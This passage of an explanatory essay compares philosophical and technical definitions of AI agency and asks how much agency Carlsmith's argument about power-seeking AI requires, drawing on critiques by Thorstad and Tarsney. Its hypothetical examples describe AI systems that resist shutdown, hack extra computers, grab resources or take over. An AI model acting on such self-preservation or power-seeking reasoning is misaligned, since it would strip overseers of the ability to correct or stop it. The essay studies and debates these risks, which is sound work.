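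| Direct impact (Dung says "efficacy") | It acts in a virtual world, or under human supervision | It acts on the physical world without help |
| Planning | It has learned that some states are useful for reaching others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Acting for reasons | Its beliefs can combine with different goals, and it revises them on new evidence | It also reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

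Only the first dimension is essential, since without goals the others would serve no purpose. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked. For example, a chess engine may plan better than a bacterium, but the bacterium can move through the physical world by itself.

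The direct-impact dimension awkwardly implies that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has reduced agency, and Dung accepts this. It seems more natural to say that she is as much an agent as ever but has lost the means to act. Still, the means to act matter a great deal to someone assessing what a machine might do.

### Is a thermostat more of an agent than a language model?

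The psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of agency starts from feedback control. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he says that nature can't prepare an organism for every situation, so some organisms pursue goals, decide how best to reach them in the situation at hand, and check how well their behavior is working. He proposes that agency developed in stages among our ancestors: early vertebrates could pursue goals, early mammals could also act intentionally, early apes became rational agents, and early humans began to act together as shared agents. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he argues that AI researchers who want human-like models could learn from this history.

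The You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, a secondary summary, concludes from his 2025 analysis that a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent but a language model isn't. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap. A language model, on its account, responds to prompts without maintaining goals.

The thermostat comparison is useful because it separates agency from intelligence. But a person sets the thermostat's target, so the thermostat maintains a goal without choosing it. It is also not entirely clear that language models have no goals while they work. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before it began a line of verse and chose earlier words in the line to suit it, although this goal lasted only for that line.

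*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that brains developed mainly to control bodies, with prediction as a by-product, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and then adapt it for control. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code and repeats until every test passes has much the same feedback loop as a thermostat, although part of the loop is in the surrounding software. The paper suggests that dividing the loop between the model and the software makes it easier to swap tools and govern the system, but creates a bottleneck between them.

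### What recent documents mean by "AI agent"

Recent definitions mostly describe this combination of a model and software. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* adopts a definition in which an AI agent "autonomously performs tasks by designing workflows with available tools". It notes that "agency" has a narrower meaning in computer science than it usually does.

Foster contrasts agents with ordinary running programs: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". His definition requires a goal, a memory that lasts across interactions, a set of possible actions and observations, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do when the agent needs to act. A person supplies the goal and oversees the agent but doesn't direct each step. A language model with no lasting memory is not an agent under this definition. Neither is software that applies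 a fixed set of corrections whenever a computer system drifts from its intended state, however long it runs unattended.

Foster also distinguishes current agents from older planning programs, which searched within a model written by engineers. An agent must work out, while acting, what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible. Carlsmith does not make this distinction, so our map robot counts as an agentic planner, although Foster would say it lacks full agency.

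Chai and Railton use a more generous standard, based on seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and acting independently. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a limited kind of agent if it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when it detects dust, but a motion-sensitive light switch hardly counts.

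Official documents have tended to define systems or levels of autonomy instead of agents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an "AI system" partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and doesn't require intention or experience. The engineering organization SAE ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5 according to how much the car does without the driver. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a single scale can mislead, because a robot may manage alone on an orderly factory floor and need help in a crowded street. They quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as saying that measures of autonomy "must encompass many dimensions".

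### Four systems under eight definitions

The first table shows what each definition includes. Ward and colleagues define intention, not agency, but their definition is useful for comparison.

| Definition | Intention | Autonomy | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard theory | Yes, with mental states that cause the action | Setting one's own final goals not required | Conscious deliberation not required |
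| Minimal agency (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Self-maintenance and activity from within | No |
| Ward and colleagues | Choosing an action for its outcome | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | No | Running independently and taking initiative | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | Yes | As in the weak notion | Emotions, though perhaps not felt |
| Dung | One of five dimensions | One of five dimensions | No |
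| Tomasello's feedback control | Only in the more complex kinds of agent | Acting on a goal that the system maintains | Not part of the feedback loop |
| Foster | No | Working out its own actions for a goal that a person may supply | No |
| Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | Only choosing actions for predicted outcomes | No need to set goals or act between tasks | No |

The table below applies these definitions to an ordinary thermostat, a chess engine that searches through possible moves, a chatbot that only writes replies, and a software agent that uses a language model, tools and a lasting memory to finish a task. Several verdicts are judgments about how a definition applies, and its author might disagree. The strong notion has no row of its own because its verdicts depend on the same dispute about mental states as the standard theory's.

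| Definition | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot | Software agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard theory, for a realist | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Disputed |
| Minimal agency | No | No | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues | Probably not | Yes, within the game | For some outcomes | For some outcomes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | No | No, it lacks social ability | Partly, it lacks initiative | Yes |
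| Dung | Simple goals and direct impact | Goals and planning | Simple goals, but no autonomy or direct impact | Goals, planning and some direct impact |
| Tomasello's feedback control | Yes | Arguably | No | Yes, if it checks its progress toward a goal |
| Foster | No | No, it plans within fixed rules | No, if it has no lasting memory | Yes |
| Agentic planning | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, when its plans guide its actions |

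The chatbot is the hardest case for agentic planning, because its replies alone may not reveal whether it chose them by predicting their effects. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires evidence about both its architecture and its behavior, and the experiments on rhyming couplets support this.

The systems in the last two columns may also use the same neural network. If an engineer gives a chatbot a memory, some tools and a loop that keeps it working until a task is done, Foster's verdict changes from no to yes, although the network's weights stay the same. For Barandiaran and colleagues, nothing important has changed, because the new system still doesn't produce or sustain itself.

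## How much agency do arguments about power-seeking AI assume?

Which of these definitions to use depends on what it is for. Carlsmith wrote his for the argument that AI systems that plan toward goals may seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. If a weaker kind of agency would also lead to power-seeking, the argument applies to more systems than his definition covers, and if a stronger kind is needed, it applies to fewer.

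### The steps of the argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to gain power. It would be trying to gain power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

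| Step | What the system needs |
| --- | --- |
| The system aims to supply only town A | A goal |
| More computing power, or staying in control, would help it do so | Nothing further, since this is a fact about the world |
| The system has information that this is so | A model of consequences that covers power |
| It considers a plan that involves taking power | A choice among plans |
| That plan comes out best | Goals that favor the plan overall, including any that count against it |
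| It carries the plan out | Behavior that sticks to the plan |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help achieve a great many other goals. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim, and allows that a system could plan for town A without considering plans that involve taking power.

The model of consequences has to be much broader than a street map. Carlsmith says a planner has "strategic awareness" if the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Our map robot lacks it too, however well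 it searches.

The argument predicts that a system will seek power by default if it is planning toward a flawed goal, power would serve that goal, and its models let it recognize this. Carlsmith says he tried to define his terms so that such predictions would be valid. This makes the inference from planning to power-seeking more secure, but it makes it harder to show that a real system meets the definitions. He warns that looser concepts may not support the prediction, and that people may switch between loose and strict ones without noticing.

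### Carlsmith's later conditions

In an essay from February 2025, Carlsmith spells out what an AI would have to be like to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. Four conditions concern its agency:

- It can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
- Planning of this kind drives its behavior in the case at hand, so being able to write a good plan isn't enough.
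- Its later behavior is coherent enough for it to complete the plan. People often fail here, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops.
- The plans it considers include a rogue one, which requires something like strategic awareness.

The arguments also assume that the AI cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to get power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

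Finally, the rogue plan has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money if she has to spend it on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

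Carlsmith thought AI agents in early 2025 already met the first three agency conditions and cared about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to judge whether they considered rogue plans or looked far enough ahead.

### Does "searching over plans" require a search algorithm?

The first condition sounds like the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an internal search. Taken literally, the condition might exclude the Sokoban network, which seems to improve a plan through local rules without comparing complete plans. In that case, Carlsmith would have brought back the kind of requirement he avoided in 2021.

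He probably doesn't mean it literally. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), contains the same condition, but a footnote leaves open what counts as planning and refers readers to the section with his 2021 definition. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the 2021 report also says that agentic planning need not be "a literal planning algorithm".

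We can also give the condition a predictive meaning. Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI that doesn't consider a rogue plan it would have rejected anyway and one that doesn't consider a rogue plan it would have chosen. His example of the second is a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbor. If someone mentions the idea, the sociopath may do it, while an honest person still won't. So whether a system considers a plan can affect what it does, and we can describe this difference without saying how the system generates plans.

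"Driven by planning" is harder to interpret in terms of behavior alone, because the phrase is about what caused the behavior. In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's network had computed the winning move, but something else determined which move it played. This condition therefore fits the process reading of the 2021 definition better, although it still doesn't specify an algorithm.

### Planning well without large-scale goals

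Richard Ngo, who found the idea of explicit representation tricky, divides agency into six traits that come in degrees:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behavior, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges those plans by the value of their outcomes.
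- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
- Coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Suppose the delivery firm installs an AI dispatcher to direct all its robots. The dispatcher compares thousands of schedules, picks the one that delivers the most parcels, and makes a new one when a bridge closes. Its model includes the computer it runs on and the staff who can switch it off. The model may also include the fact that controlling the firm's budget would let the dispatcher buy more robots next month. But the dispatcher counts only today's parcels, so it has no reason to pursue long-term power, even though it scores high on every trait except scale. It might still take charging points that another team needs this afternoon.

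Ngo doubts that the goals of advanced AI would stay this small. Evolution never favored caring about events centuries away, yet some people do, so goals that a system learns on small tasks may also grow in scope. Developers may want this, because a system that runs a company has to look years ahead. But Ngo also thinks agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, so a system trained only to answer questions might become extremely capable without most of them.

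### How weak can the agency be?

The argument can do without much that other definitions require, including experience and self-maintenance. Other omissions matter more:

| If the system… | Does the argument still apply? |
| --- | --- |
| has no explicit objective or search procedure | Yes, if its choices depend on information about what power would lead to |
| consists of parts that don't plan | Yes, if the whole system plans |
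| plans only on some occasions | Yes, on those occasions |
| has no model of people or power | No |
| writes plans that don't guide its actions | No |
| never considers plans that involve taking power | No, as long as this remains true |
| cares only about the next few hours | Only for power it can get and use quickly |
| relies on stored predictions of where actions lead | Mainly for ways of gaining power that it has already learned |

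Systems in the last row use something like a successor representation. They might repeat a way of gaining resources that worked in training, but they would be unlikely to invent a new one.

The system's goals also don't have to be separate from the rest of its cognition. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if we can divide a system's cognition into a goal and an engine that pursues it, and "messy" if goals, sub-goals, beliefs and abilities are mixed. He notes that talk of AI systems pursuing goals tends to suggest the clean kind. A messy system could still seek power, but predicting when would be harder, since it might pursue some means for their own sake and overlook others.

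Carlsmith even sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention agency. Suppose a system brings about an outcome in many complex situations, and we have reason to expect it to do so in a new one. If seeking power would bring about the outcome there, we should expect the system to seek power. A simulation by OpenAI gives this some support. Two teams of AI players trained at hide-and-seek both learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they earned rewards only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning they did.

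But the blocks and ramps were useful during training, so the players had many chances to learn this. To predict a new kind of power-seeking, we need a reason to expect the system to keep producing the outcome in an unfamiliar situation. Planning is one such reason, and it is hard to think of another as good. Carlsmith adds that this version is weaker if training also discouraged visible power-seeking.

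### Would capable agents want that much power?

Even a system that plans brilliantly might not want to take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

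The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which doesn't follow from Goal Realization. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

Some researchers have tried to support the argument with theorems. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), show that in certain environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and choose one of three rooms to remain in. Being off comes first in only 6 of the 24 ways to rank these four outcomes, so staying on is better in the other 18.

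One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Another objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the "off" state with ten harmless Dreamland states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. There are now 13 possible outcomes, and a harmless one comes first in 10 out of 13 rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. If one replies that a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what agents would do.

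Thorstad's remaining objection is that training doesn't choose an agent's values at random from all the possible ways to rank its options. He says he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime, even though it creates many more possible rankings that favor crime.

These objections seem decisive against predicting an agent's behavior just by counting possible goals, but they don't show that training will produce safe goals. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. Its answer is weak evidence about what a system would do as an agent, since models often don't act on the plans they write.

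*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). Tarsney uses decision trees and assumes nothing about the agent's final goals. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals, so the result may not help much in predicting what the agent will do. It helps more when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

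Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which Carlsmith doesn't require of an agentic planner. Tarsney's result therefore formally supports only part of Carlsmith's argument.

Carlsmith concedes much of the criticism. He now thinks his 2021 report paid too little attention to an AI's incentives as a whole, and he credits Thorstad and others with making similar points. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that an AI can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the risk of failure and find a route that doesn't conflict with any of its scruples.

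Without that assumption, takeover can be irrational even for an AI with a single goal. Carlsmith discusses an AI whose only task is to make one paperclip, and which takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Suppose it is already 99.9 per cent sure, and that attempting takeover would remove the remaining doubt but carry a 1 per cent chance that people destroy the paperclip. The attempt would lower its chance of success to 99 per cent, so it should not try, and better planning would only help it recognise this.

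### Could services replace agents?

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes another way to avoid the danger, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, in which superintelligence could take the form of many narrow systems for particular tasks, without any general agent. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives some reasons to take this seriously, including that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and that specialized systems may need less of it.

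Carlsmith offers three replies. He gives the most weight to the first, that planning is useful because many valuable jobs involve choosing actions for their results in unfamiliar situations. Second, training one general planner and adapting it may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks. Third, planning may arise unintentionally, either inside a single system or from the interaction of several.

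His example of an automated chief executive, whose parts plan only in combination, shows why using separate services isn't enough to avoid the argument. Drexler's approach would avoid it only if the combined system also failed to meet one of its necessary conditions, for example because people made the important choices. Carlsmith does think we can probably get a lot of useful work from AI that doesn't meet his conditions. In 2021 he wrote that it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

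### Catastrophe without an AI agent

An AI might contribute to a catastrophe without having any agency, because a person could do the planning. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without having goals of its own, because the people behind it had chosen the target and planned the attack. Someone with far more capable AI might similarly use it to seize power over a whole society. People could also give AI systems more and more control without the systems ever seeking it.

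A person and an AI may together form an agentic planner, but Carlsmith doesn't count systems as AI agents if people make up a significant part of them, and he limits his argument to AI that seeks power itself. He focuses on such AI because it would actively resist people's efforts to stop it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident doesn't try to spread.

This possibility therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it means that AI without agency isn't automatically safe. It also calls for different precautions. Making a powerful AI less of an agent would do little to stop a person who is directing it, but that person needs access to the AI, which governments can restrict, and has to give it instructions, which investigators may be able to trace.
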